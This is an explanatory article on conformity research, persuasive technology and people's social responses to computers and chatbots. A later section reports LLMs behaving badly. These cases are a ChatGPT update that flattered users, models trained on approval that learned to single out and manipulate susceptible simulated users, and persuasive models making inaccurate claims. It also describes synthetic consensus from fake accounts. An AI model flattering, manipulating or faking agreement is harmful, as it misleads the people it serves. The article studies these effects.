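# Conformity and persuasive technology: how computers and AI systems lead people to follow others

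## Conformity and how a computer can bring it about

Conformity is a change in a person's answer, opinion or behaviour that brings it into line with a group's. Social psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mostly with groups of people in a room, but a computer can bring it about too. A website can display how many people chose an option, a chatbot can give its opinion alongside the members of a team, and one operator can run hundreds of accounts that seem to belong to different citizens. Many such uses fall under persuasive technology, which is interactive technology designed to change attitudes or behaviour without coercion. The American psychologist BJ Fogg named the study of computers as persuaders "captology" in the 1990s. The worry about AI systems is that they make it easy to create the appearance of agreement. How serious that is depends on how a group's agreement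 affects people, and why.

### Asch's line-judging experiments

The best-known evidence of conformity comes from Solomon Asch, a psychologist at Swarthmore College. Earlier researchers had told students what most of their peers preferred and found that the students' stated preferences then shifted. Asch distrusted how easily this worked, because the students may only have given the answers they thought a good subject should give. So he chose a question with an obvious right answer.

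In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) had seven to nine male college students sit in a classroom and say in turn which of three lines on one card matched the line on another. All but one of the students worked for Asch. The one real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all named the same wrong line, which differed from the correct one by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 men who faced a unanimous majority answered wrongly in 36.8% of the rounds where the majority was wrong.

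Subjects varied widely around the average. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) gives the full distribution: 29 of the 123 subjects never made an error, six made the maximum of twelve, and the median was three. The typical subject therefore answered correctly in nine of the twelve rounds, and Asch stressed that the lines influenced the answers more than the group did.

Asch then varied the number of opponents. A single opponent had little effect (3.6% errors). Two raised the error rate to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, and it stayed between 31% and 37% with larger groups of up to fifteen. This levelling-off at three may not hold for other tasks, and it probably depends on why people follow the group.

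Breaking the group's unanimity reduced errors far more than shrinking the group did. With one partner who gave the right answers, subjects erred only a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors also dropped, to 9%, when a lone dissenter chose a line even worse than the majority's. If the partner went over to the majority after six rounds, the subject's errors rose to about the level of someone who had never had a partner. They rose less if the partner left the room, saying he had an appointment with the dean. If these results hold on a screen, three participants giving false answers would influence a person nearly as much as fifteen, and one visible dissenter could remove most of that influence.

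Subjects also conformed less when they could answer in greater privacy. Asch had 14 men arrive "late" and write their answers down while the majority spoke aloud. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual figure. In the main experiment, when the majority picked the worse of the two wrong lines, most subjects who erred picked it too, but none of the 14 picked it. The sample was small, and the answers were not fully private, because all but one of the men assumed that the experimenter would compare their sheets with what the others had said. Asch wanted someone to run the test with no group in the room, just telling the subject how other people had judged, which is almost exactly what a computer does when it displays the percentage of people who chose each answer.

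Later experiments have reproduced Asch's basic result. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) describe an experiment at the University of Bern in spring 2021 that placed students one at a time among five confederates. The analysis included 202 students. The confederates were unanimously wrong in six of ten rounds, and the students erred 33% of the time in those rounds. Among the roughly half of students who earned one Swiss franc for each right answer, the error rate was 25%. Nobody judged the lines alone, so some errors on the harder comparisons may have been honest mistakes. The paper also cites a 1996 meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith, which found an average of 25% across 44 strict replications. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2019 experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina with 35.4%. Asch's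 own figure is thus on the high side, and a quarter to a third is a safer estimate, though it comes mostly from students among strangers.

The Bern students also answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics after hearing the confederates' answers. 72% of the students supported more power for trade unions when the confederates did, compared with 29% when the confederates opposed it. Across the five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader compare this with the 33% from the line task, but the two numbers measure different things. The 38 points are the gap between students who heard opposite answers, so each group of confederates presumably shifted opinions by less than that. The questions were also mild, and many of the students may never have thought much about them.

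### Why people go along

Asch's subjects gave the same wrong answers for different reasons. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others kept seeing the lines correctly but went along to avoid looking defective. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard gave these motives the names still used today. Informational influence is "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." Normative influence is an influence to conform to other people's positive expectations, that is, to follow them in order to win acceptance or avoid standing out. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them in their experiment.

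Deutsch and Gerard had 101 New York students judge Asch's lines under several conditions, with three other judges who were wrong on 24 of 36 rounds. Students who sat face to face with the three made 7.08 errors on average. Other students sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw lights that supposedly showed the other three's answers but were controlled by a hidden accomplice. These students made 5.92 errors, still many more than people make alone. Since nobody could show disapproval of their answers, much of the remaining conformity was probably informational, but not all of it, because many students had not realized that their answers were anonymous.

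Another set of students worked behind the same partitions but were told that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate teams out of twenty would win theatre tickets. Their errors doubled, to an average of 12.47. The prize made them less accurate, apparently because they felt an obligation to their teammates, which seven of the 15 mentioned without prompting. Writing down their own answers on a sheet of paper before seeing anyone else's reduced students' errors to an average of fewer than three, whether they sat face to face or behind partitions.

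People conform more when they are uncertain. Students in the same experiment made more errors when the lines had disappeared before anyone answered. The effect of paying people for accuracy also seems to depend on how sure they are, though Franzen and Mader, who review the studies, call the evidence inconclusive. In one study, by Robert Baron and colleagues, a cash prize for accuracy halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task and raised it on a hard one. In another, by Syon Bhanot and Charles Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions online with the most popular answer on display, and paying them for correct answers made them follow it more. These results conflict less than they seem to, because someone who wants to be right should follow the crowd only when they don't know the answer themselves.

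People who conform may or may not keep the group's view once the group has gone. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici distinguished compliance, in which people go along outwardly without changing their belief, from conversion, in which the belief itself changes, often later and without the person noticing. In his theory, people who disagree with a majority compare themselves with it and think about how to fit in, so they comply. People who disagree with a persistent minority look again at the issue to find out what the minority could be seeing, and some of them convert.

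Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, ran an experiment with 46 women students in Paris. Ten were a control group who wrote their answers privately and heard nobody else's. Each of the other 36 looked at blue slides with a confederate who kept calling them green. The experimenter had given them invented statistics in which either 81.8% or 18.2% of earlier viewers had also seen green. Very few women said "green" aloud in either condition. The women also reported the afterimage they saw on a white screen, which is normally the complement of the colour just viewed. Those who believed the confederate's view was a minority one reported afterimages that had shifted towards the complement of green. Those who believed it was the majority view reported no such shift, and neither did the control group.

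That effect would be startling if it held up, but Moscovici and Personnaz called their results provisional. They found the same pattern in 28 more women, but another team found that a majority also shifted the afterimage once the confederate had left the room. The broader claim about minorities has firmer support. *Self definition defensive processing and influence* (1996), by Wood, Pool and colleagues, describes a synthesis of 97 experiments in which people agreed with a minority less on direct measures than on indirect ones. The claim that majorities produce only compliance is much more doubtful. A rival theory, attributed to Diane Mackie in Panteion University's lecture slides *Majority & Minority Influence*, predicts that people think harder about a majority's message because they expect it to be valid. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*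 (2018) reports that people conformed to a group in their private answers as well as their public ones. The distinction between compliance and conversion is useful, but the size of the group does not determine which one follows.

### When following a majority is reasonable

Informational influence can be reasonable when sources judge independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and a source that is right 60% of the time endorses it. The source is 1.5 times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (0.6 divided by 0.4), so the odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% chance that the claim is true. Each further independent source that agrees multiplies the odds by 3/2 again. Three sources in agreement raise the probability to 77% (odds of 27 to 8), and five raise it to 88% (243 to 32). A person who followed five such sources when they agreed would be wrong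 about one time in eight, although each source alone is wrong four times in ten.

This result depends on the sources judging independently. If two of three sources merely repeat the third, their agreement was certain from the start and adds no evidence. The odds stay at 3 to 2 and the claim's probability at 60%, even with three thousand copies. If each of the two followers copies the first source half the time and judges for itself otherwise, agreement among all three raises the probability to about 66%. Sources are worse than copies if whoever controls them would have them endorse the claim whether or not it was true. Their agreement is no evidence at all, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

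The same reasoning makes the subjects who yielded in Asch's experiment look less foolish. Someone who judges correctly 99% of the time, and who hears three equally good and independent judges contradict him, ought to conclude that he is wrong, unless he suspects a trick. But if the other two are only echoing the first, he faces just one independent judgment against his own and has no reason to give way. Many of the men who went along told Asch they suspected this, and that the others were probably "sheep" following the first to answer. According to Asch, one who gave in ten times thought the experiment would have worked equally well with only "the first guy" present. The men gave these explanations afterward and may have been partly saving face. Still, their accounts suggest that a person can recognize copied agreement and follow it anyway, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on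 telling people where the agreement came from.

### Three routes through a computer

A computer can report what real people do. Psychologists call this information a descriptive norm, and the popular answers shown in the trivia study are an example. The influence is likely to be mainly informational, because no group needs to be present or watching. Following the figures is often sensible if they are accurate and the people counted chose independently. But a running count tends to become less informative, because later visitors see it before they choose and some of them copy earlier choices.

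A computer can also act as a member of the group, with people knowing that it is a machine. This has become much easier with the large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and can hold a conversation and write arguments. An AI agent is an AI system, now usually run on an LLM, that takes its own turns in a conversation or task. Deutsch and Gerard foresaw part of this in 1955. They thought that a person who judges two lines and then learns that a trusted "measuring or computing machine" disagrees may well reconsider, and that this influence could hardly be called normative. Their machine did not talk, though, and whether people mind standing out in front of one that does has to be tested by experiment. Agents that run on the same LLM may also share its mistakes, so it is unclear how many separate sources several agents amount to.

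Finally, a computer can present machines as people. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, one accomplice used a few switches to control panel lights that stood for three imaginary students, whom the experimenters called "electrical stooges". The students who watched the lights made nearly as many errors as those who faced live confederates. The modern counterpart is synthetic consensus, the appearance that many people agree when machines under common control produce all the voices. It can exert both kinds of influence at once, because the audience believes there are other people to learn from and to stand out among. By the arithmetic above, synthetic consensus deserves the least weight of the three, but its audience has the least chance of knowing this.

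## Captology: Fogg's study of computers as persuaders

BJ Fogg coined the word "captology" in 1993, according to MIT Technology Review (2010), while he was a graduate student in experimental psychology at Stanford. The "capt" stands for "computers as persuasive technologies". His book *Persuasive Technology* (2003) dates the first programs designed to change people's habits to the 1970s and 1980s, when a few systems aimed to improve health or raise productivity at work. One was the Body Awareness Resource Network, a late-1970s program for adolescents.

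Fogg took the word to other researchers in 1997 at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. In *Captology*, the notice for a discussion group there, Fogg (1997) wrote that education, advertising and health promotion had all touched on the subject but that no discipline had made it a main concern. He had benign uses in mind: a CD-ROM that gets children to eat more vegetables, a pocket computer that helps students manage their money, and a web agent that encourages a retired couple to keep building their home page. The group adopted the name, but its discussion suffered because members lacked shared definitions.

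### Why a persuasive computer needs someone's intent

A year later, in *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think about something. This definition requires intent. A rainstorm that makes people buy umbrellas isn't persuasion, because no one intended it. If an umbrella manufacturer found a way to make it rain, the storm might count as a persuasive tactic.

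Fogg, citing the computer ethicists Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, held that machines have no intentions. A computer can therefore be persuasive only if it inherits intent from people, who can supply it in three ways. Designers supply it when they build a product to persuade its users (endogenous intent), as the makers of the Health Hero video games did to improve children's health habits. Distributors supply it when they give someone a product for that purpose (exogenous intent). Fogg's example is a mother who gives her son a Palm Pilot, an early electronic organizer, hoping he will become more organized. Users supply it themselves (autogenous intent) when, for example, they buy a calorie-counting device to change how they eat.

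One product can inherit intent from several people. Suppose an office uses an app that ranks employees by how far they walk. The developer designed it to make people walk more, the employer handed it out for the same reason, and one employee may have asked for it because she knows she keeps up with a group. Unlike her colleagues, she chose the pressure. Fogg warned that the categories overlap, and that observers can easily see intent where there is none or miss it where it exists.

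Fogg also advised researchers to judge persuasive computers by changes in behaviour rather than attitudes. Behaviour is harder to change, matters more to people who want practical results, and can be measured without relying on what people report about themselves. This advice has a drawback for the study of conformity, because behaviour alone cannot distinguish compliance from conversion. An employee who walks more while the ranking is on the wall may stop when it comes down. Fogg was aware of this problem, at least where computers watch people, and titled part of the discussion of surveillance in *Persuasive Technology* "Public Compliance without Private Acceptance".

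### Tools, media and social actors

Fogg's best-known idea is the functional triad, which describes three roles in which computers persuade. As a tool, a computer makes something possible or easier to do. As a medium, it conveys content or an experience. As a social actor, it behaves in some way like a living being, by having a face or a voice, playing a part such as coach or opponent, or following social rules such as greeting people and taking turns. Most products mix these roles. To illustrate how a designer could use them, Fogg imagined a device that encourages an organization's staff to recycle paper.

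| Role | How it can persuade | Fogg's example of a product | The paper-recycling device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Makes an action easier, makes it seem achievable, or gives information for a decision | A heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the pulse leaves a preset range | Weighs the paper and calculates how many trees it has saved |
| Medium | Lets people experience causes and effects | A museum exhibit where visitors make imaginary sexual choices and learn how these affect their chance of contracting HIV | Displays a tree that grows as people add paper |
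| Social actor | Establishes social norms, invokes social rules, gives social support or sanction | A CD-ROM character who urges children to eat fruit and vegetables and praises those who do | Thanks people aloud, or has a tree character that smiles and tells funny stories |

The device would inherit intent from both its designers and the managers who installed it. Fogg thought it would have autogenous intent only if the whole organization chose it, not just the management.

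Conformity fits into Fogg's triad under the social actor, which he lists as able to establish norms and to reward or punish people socially. He did not explain how a computer would establish a norm, though. The CD-ROM character and the talking recycling bin both use praise, which doesn't require a group. To draw on conformity, the bin would have to refer to other people in the office, perhaps by displaying how many had recycled that week, much as home energy reports compare a household's electricity use with its neighbours'.

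But a bin that displays a percentage conveys information, as a tool or medium does in Fogg's scheme, rather than behaving like a living being. A computer can therefore convey a norm in any of the three roles, so the triad is a poor guide to where conformity will occur. *Captology*, Atkinson's (2006) critical review of Fogg's book, recommended some changes to the triad's categories. The triad is more useful for distinguishing a machine that people treat as having an opinion from one that passes on the opinions of others, a distinction needed in experiments on conformity.

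### Social influence in the 2003 book

Fogg's book covers social influence in two chapters, and chapter 5 deals with influence that comes from the computer itself. Fogg describes five kinds of cue that lead people to respond to a computer socially: physical features, psychological ones such as a personality, language, social dynamics such as returning a favour, and social roles such as doctor or teacher. He cites experiments as evidence. In one, people working for a computer that had helped them earlier did almost twice as much work as other participants. In another, people went along more with a computer's suggestions when it was labelled a teammate.

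Fogg thought these reactions were automatic, and in *Persuasive Technology* he calls people "hardwired" to respond to things that seem alive. If he was right, knowing that a teammate is a machine should give people little protection from its influence. But he conceded that no study had shown exactly how computers trigger social responses. This matters because a tendency to be polite to a computer does not establish that people mind disagreeing with one.

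Fogg discusses conformity directly in chapter 8, on mobile and networked devices, in a part titled "Leveraging Conformity—and Resistance". It comes between discussions of social comparison and learning from other people's example. According to Fogg, a networked product can use normative influence, or peer pressure, to make a person more likely to adopt or avoid a behaviour. The influence here comes from other people, and the computer connects them.

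*Persuasive Technology* opens the same chapter by describing the advantage of reaching people at the right time and place, such as when a student has just sat down to work in the library. Group pressure can use this advantage too. Asch's subjects faced a majority in a classroom, but a phone can show someone a majority's opinion at the moment of decision. It can just as easily connect them with a dissenter. In Asch's experiment, having one partner who gave the right answers eliminated most of the errors, so a person under pressure from people nearby might need only one like-minded contact to hold out.

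### Deception and the limits of persuasion

In 1998 Fogg asked every designer of persuasive technology to respect a few core values: avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom. To spot questionable products, he compared what each party stood to gain or lose. When a slot machine has animation and narration, the casino earns more and the gambler loses time and money. Software that seems to require registration, and then dials the company to transfer personal information, benefits the company and harms the customer. By 2003 his definition of persuasion itself excluded deception as well as coercion, and his chapter on ethics had a section called "Methods That Always Are Unethical".

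This rule clearly allows two of the three ways a computer can bring about conformity: an accurate count of what other customers chose, and a chatbot that joins a team openly as a chatbot. It excludes the third, hundreds of accounts that pose as citizens, which strictly speaking are not persuasive technology. The exclusion keeps the term respectable, but it puts the most worrying use of conformity outside the field best prepared to study it.

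Honest persuasion can be objectionable too. Pacific Standard's *The Invisible, Manipulative Power of Persuasive Technology* describes criticisms made by Bran Knowles, a researcher who worked on a system to encourage people to shop locally. She wrote that the question of whether such techniques are manipulative "has escaped serious scrutiny within the computing community." She also doubted that designers always know which behaviour is better. Few people would object to an app that helps smokers quit, but nobody had proved that local spending makes a community richer, so the goal of an app that promotes it is closer to a political one.

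Fogg's remedy was mainly education. He argued that people who understand persuasive technology can choose products that help them and recognize the tactics used on them. He wanted researchers to act as watchdogs who identify techniques, measure their intended and unintended effects, publish the results and, if a product is harmful, take action or urge others to. Education probably helps less against conformity than against a misleading registration screen, because many of Asch's subjects went along with the group even though they suspected that the others were copying. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab, which Fogg started in 1997, has since moved from persuasive technology to design for healthy behaviour change, though it still publicizes its work on ethics.

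### Social influence as a set of design features

Other researchers turned Fogg's ideas into instructions for designers. The most widely used set is the persuasive systems design model, which Harri Oinas-Kukkonen and Marja Harjumaa of the University of Oulu in Finland published in 2009. It lists 28 features in four groups of seven. One group helps users with their main task, one covers the system's dialogue with them, such as praise and reminders, and one makes the system credible. The last group, social support, consists of social learning, social comparison, normative influence, social facilitation, cooperation, competition and recognition. All seven have counterparts in Fogg's eighth chapter.

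Only some of the seven features have much to do with conformity. Normative influence involves it by definition, and people who see what others do may copy them. Competition rewards a person for doing better than the group, which is nearly the opposite of matching it. Evidence that "social features" work therefore does not by itself show that conformity works.

Stibe (2015), in *Advancing Typology of Computer-Supported Influence*, argued that work on computers as social actors had concentrated on single humanlike machines and neglected influence from other users. He distinguished persuasion, which starts from someone's agenda and relies on argument, from social influence, which comes from the presence and behaviour of other people and is harder to control. A computer may carry influence from one person to another, as email does, or exert influence its designers built in. Stibe added a third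 kind, computer-moderated influence, in which the computer strengthens, weakens or reverses an effect depending on what other users are doing.

Stibe's example is a jogging app that displays how many people are out running at that moment. On a fine morning in Stanford the number is 374, and the user feels like joining them. In heavy rain in Eindhoven it is 12, and on a freezing morning in Chicago it is 0, which would discourage most people. Stibe made up these figures to illustrate the idea and did not test it on joggers, but he is surely right that a live count can discourage the behaviour it should promote. A leaderboard has the same weakness, because it stops motivating anyone who falls behind. A preset message about what most people do avoids this problem, but Stibe expected its effect to fade because the message never changes.

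He advised designers to build in a control. When fewer than twenty people are jogging in Chicago, the app could replace the live count with the average for that time of day, taken over the past month or over ten days with similar weather. Every number shown would be true, but if the app always displays the more encouraging figure, the user gets a reason to run every morning without learning whether this is a good morning to run. A low count might have been a useful warning about ice. The app would then be a mild case of a source that endorses a claim whether or not it is true. Clearly labeling the average would satisfy Fogg's rule against deception, but the user still wouldn't see the live count, which is more useful.

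### Whether social features work

Reviews of persuasive technology give these features weaker support than their popularity suggests. In 2025 Lee Valentine and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 92 randomized trials of mental health apps and counted the persuasive design features in each app. They found no link between the number of features and either how much the apps helped people or how much people used them. Because the count combined social features with reminders, praise and other features, it could have hidden the effect of a social feature that works well. The finding still weighs against the idea that designers can improve an app just by adding more persuasive features.

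An earlier and broader review by Juho Hamari, Jonna Koivisto and Tuomas Pakkanen was more favourable. They examined 95 studies in 2014, and most reported that the technology had succeeded at least partly. But few studies in this field are randomized trials. Many rely on self-reported behaviour and on volunteers, who may already have been exercising or saving energy before they signed up. Volunteers do not always distort the result, and Francesca Cellina and colleagues found no sign of this bias when they looked for it in a trial of a travel app. Still, a before-and-after improvement among volunteers is weak evidence about a whole product and even weaker evidence about any one of its features.

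The 2012 review by Saskia Kelders and colleagues bears most directly on social support. It analysed 83 online health programs to find what predicted whether people kept using them as intended, which about half did. More dialogue features, more contact with a counsellor and more frequent updates all predicted better adherence. Social features were not significant predictors, but the average program used only 1.2 of the seven social features, so there was little variation from which to detect an effect.

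These findings don't contradict Asch, because his subjects faced a unanimous group in the same room, whereas a user of a health app can ignore the other users or close the app. But the reviews do suggest that a designer cannot expect a feature named after a laboratory effect of 25% or 33% to have a similar effect. Fogg gave a related warning in 1998 that if a certain program persuades better than a certain video, the result holds for those two products and not for computers and videos in general. He recommended comparing versions of the same technology that differ in one feature. For conformity, that would mean comparing the same app with and without the group.

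### Tactics that nobody chose

Fogg's definition assumes that machines have no intentions of their own. This caused little difficulty in 1998, because people had written or approved nearly everything a persuasive program did. An LLM, however, acquires much of its behaviour by producing many answers in training, which strengthens those that score well, and the tactic that scores best may be one that nobody thought of.

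Fogg's definition covers some of these cases. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had LLMs discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers had asked for persuasion but had not asked for inaccurate claims. These systems still count as persuasive technology, because Fogg requires an intent to change attitudes or behaviour but does not require anyone to choose each tactic deliberately. His rule against deception is harder to apply, because a false claim normally counts as deception only if somebody means to mislead.

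An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 is a harder case. The updated model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In the 1990s, Fogg and his Stanford colleague Clifford Nass had studied flattery by computers as a technique that a designer might use on purpose, but OpenAI had not chosen to make its model flatter people. If training a model to win approval counted as intending to affect people's attitudes, at least towards the product, then almost every commercial product would be persuasive, and Fogg's distinction between planned effects and side effects would be lost.

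Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues produced a similar effect in an experiment they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained LLMs to win approval from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else. The experiment cannot show how often real people would be taken in, but it does show that training can produce both a tactic and a choice of targets without anyone having selected either.

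Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger had already proposed a definition for such cases in 2023. They call a system manipulative if it behaves as though it were deliberately and covertly trying to change someone because it has an incentive to. An investigator can test for this without deciding whether the machine has a mind, for instance by removing the incentive and seeing whether the behaviour stops. This approach is better for finding out what a system does to people, because nobody has to prove that a person planned it.

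Fogg's approach remains better for deciding who is responsible, and it is flexible enough to cover intent formed after the design is finished. If OpenAI had noticed the flattery and kept the update because ratings rose, it would have become a distributor supplying a product to influence people. Captologists also hold makers responsible for side effects they could reasonably have predicted, and after 2025, flattery by a model trained on approval is hard to call unpredictable.

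Conformity can occur in a case that neither definition covers. Several AI agents built on the same LLM may agree with one another because they had the same training, and a person they outnumber may go along with them. This can happen even though nobody planned the agents' agreement, and even if no agent acts as though it wanted to change anyone's mind.

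## The 1996 experiment on computers as teammates, and whether it still holds

Fogg's belief that people respond automatically to things that seem alive came from the work of Clifford Nass's group at Stanford. The group's thesis, "computers are social actors" or CASA, is that people apply the social rules they use with humans to computers, even though they know computers don't warrant it. To test this, the group reran the experiments behind established findings about how people treat each other, replacing one of the people with a computer. They reported that people are polite to computers, apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices, and react to a computer's "personality" much as they react to a person's.

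Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves argued that the brain evolved fast reactions to social cues when only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour. Machines that give such cues are so recent that the brain has had no time to evolve different reactions to them. If they were right, even years of using computers should not weaken people's social reactions to them.

### The desert survival experiment

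Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested conformity in an experiment with 56 undergraduates. Each student read about being stranded in a desert and ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for survival. The student then saw a computer's ranking and exchanged typed comments with the computer about each item. The computer's comment on the flashlight, for instance, was that nothing else was reliable for signalling after dark. Afterwards the student ranked the items again.

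The program created the computer's ranking by rearranging each student's own ranking according to a fixed rule, without using any knowledge of deserts. An item the student had put second might come fifth, for example. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments were the same for everyone. The experimenters measured conformity by how close the student's final ranking was to the computer's.

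The experimenters varied only the introduction. They told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". They also told half the students in each group that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count. This made four groups of about 14 students. Both manipulations came from research on human groups, in which a team name or a shared reward had made people easier for their teammates to influence.

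The shared evaluation increased conformity (F(1,52) = 10.80), but the team name did not (F = 0.23). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and averages about 1 when a manipulation has no effect. If there were no effect, a value of at least 10.80 would occur in about one in 500 experiments. Students who shared an evaluation also felt more like part of a team, saw themselves as more similar to the computer and more cooperative, and rated its information as better and friendlier. The team name had no detectable effect on these ratings.

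Nass and colleagues did not report the average distances, so readers can't tell how many places the students moved the items. The F value implies an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. But with only 28 students on each side of the comparison, the true effect could plausibly be between 0.3 and 1.4.

### What the shared evaluation may have done

Nass and colleagues concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a human. But none of their students worked with a human, so the comparison relies on earlier studies that used different tasks and measures. The effects in those studies were in the same direction. For example, the team prize in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also increased conformity. However, a human partner in the desert task might have influenced the students much more than the computer did, or no more than it did.

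The team name had no clear effect, which is hard to explain under CASA. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologist David Wilder, badges and a room with the team's name on it were enough to make people more open to their teammates' messages. If people apply the same rules to computers, the blue team name should have had some effect too. Nass and colleagues suggested that a name works only if it makes people feel they depend on each other, and that it might also fail among humans who know they will be judged separately. They ruled out the small sample as the reason because the F values for the name were all below 1. That argument is weak, since the conformity data are compatible with an effect as large as 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment leaves open whether a name matters, but it does not support the summary in Fogg's 2003 book that people went along more with a computer labelled a teammate.

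It is also unclear why the shared evaluation worked. Students may have felt an obligation to the computer, as some of Deutsch and Gerard's subjects did to their teammates. They may also have read the computer's comments more carefully because their evaluation was tied to the computer's, and careful readers are easier to persuade. Some may have thought that two similar rankings would look better to the evaluator. Students could have had either of these last two motives without treating the computer as a social being. The questionnaires can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because two of the three questions that measured cooperation also counted towards openness to influence.

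### Heyselaar's failed replication

The best-known challenge to CASA is Heyselaar (2023), *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which repeated a 1994 experiment on politeness by Nass's group. In the experiment, a computer taught people 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated the computer's performance either on the same machine or on an identical one in the next room. In 1994, the average score was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten people in each group. People usually rate someone's work more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does, and the participants seemed to extend this courtesy to the computer. When Heyselaar ran the test in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, both groups averaged 5.7.

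Heyselaar thinks the effect depended on novelty. The participants in 1994 used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, and a computer that praised people was new to them. She expects that chatbots and robots will also lose their social effect as people get used to them, and cites a study in which people's enthusiasm for a chatbot "friend" faded over three weeks.

That is possible, but the 1994 effect may never have been as large as it appeared. The 1994 study had only ten people per group, and Heyselaar calculated that detecting a medium-sized effect four times out of five takes 64 per group. Small experiments that find an effect often overestimate its size, so the replication may have corrected an exaggerated result rather than recorded a change in people. A text chatbot also failed to produce the effect in 2003, which seems early for the novelty of conversing with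 programs to have worn off.

Heyselaar suggests another explanation, which is that people now tend to assume computers are connected. Participants may have thought that the first machine would learn what they told the second, and so been polite on both. The scores fit this rather well, since 5.7 is close to the polite score from 1994 and far from the franker one. Still, it is risky to compare the raw scores of Stanford students in the 1990s with those of Dutch participants in 2022.

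The failed replication matters less for conformity than its title suggests. People are polite to spare others' feelings, and *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* (2026) argues that this reason disappears when users see an AI system as knowledgeable but without feelings. Someone who sees a computer that way may still follow its advice about survival gear. The replication therefore gives some reason to doubt that computers exert normative influence, but almost none to doubt that they exert informational influence. Heyselaar herself called for direct replications of the other CASA experiments.

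### Comparing a computer with a person

Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, used the same desert task and added the comparison with a human partner that the teammate experiment lacked. They had 130 students discuss the items by text with a partner whose replies were all scripted. Some students believed the partner was a computer program, and others believed it was the student in the next room.

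Students who believed they were talking to a person wrote longer comments than those who believed they were talking to a program (34.9 words on average, compared with 27.9). They also made more remarks that dealt with the relationship, such as compliments, concessions, commands and insults (11.9 on average, compared with 2.8). When the script was bossy, assertive students responded with sarcasm and annoyance if they thought a person had written it, but took the same words calmly if they thought they came from a program.

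Yet students rated the two partners as equally expert. Believing their partner was human changed how much they cared about the relationship, but apparently not how much they thought the partner knew. This is what we would expect if a computer can exert informational influence but little normative influence. The students' final rankings could have shown whether they conformed more to a partner they believed was human, but Shechtman and Horowitz reported no result for these rankings. Students told the supposed person more often that they accepted its advice, but this may only have been politeness.

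A much larger comparison had similar results. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, of people who dealt with either a machine or a human that performed equally well. Across 22 studies, "social alignment", which includes taking a partner's advice, was practically the same on average with machine and human partners (a difference of −0.004 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.09). People also relied on machines about as much as on humans when they had to take a risk. But they were much less generous or helpful towards machines (−0.65) and less inclined to behave morally towards them (−0.38).

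The figure for alignment is encouraging for CASA, but it measures more than conformity, including falling into step with a partner and choosing how close to stand. Every study paired one person with one partner, so nobody was outnumbered. The low generosity is harder to reconcile with CASA, because sharing with others is as much a social rule as listening to them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines as much as humans for their usefulness, but not as much for their own sake. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews earlier work on robots and virtual characters, and similarly describes normative conformity to machines as generally weaker than to humans, though it grows when a robot looks or behaves more like a human.

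### Tests with LLM chatbots

The computers in the early CASA experiments displayed fixed text, whereas an LLM can respond to what a person has just written, so if social cues matter, LLMs should produce stronger reactions. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people prefer chatbots that resemble them, as they tend to with other people. In the last of its three experiments, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one instructed to imitate their personality and the other to imitate its opposite. Everyone knew that both were AI. Of the participants, 64% felt closer to the matching version than to the opposite one, and the average difference in closeness between the two versions was 0.57 standard deviations.

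Similarity may be only part of the reason, because the opposite of a typical person's personality can be unpleasant. The matching version wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones, and agreeable people preferred it most strongly. People dislike an unpleasant chatbot anyway. In an experiment in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), user satisfaction averaged 2.77 for a chatbot that made aggressive jokes and 3.68 for one with no special instructions. Castiello and colleagues had also asked their participants to work out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. This invites people to react socially, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they would have done so unprompted.

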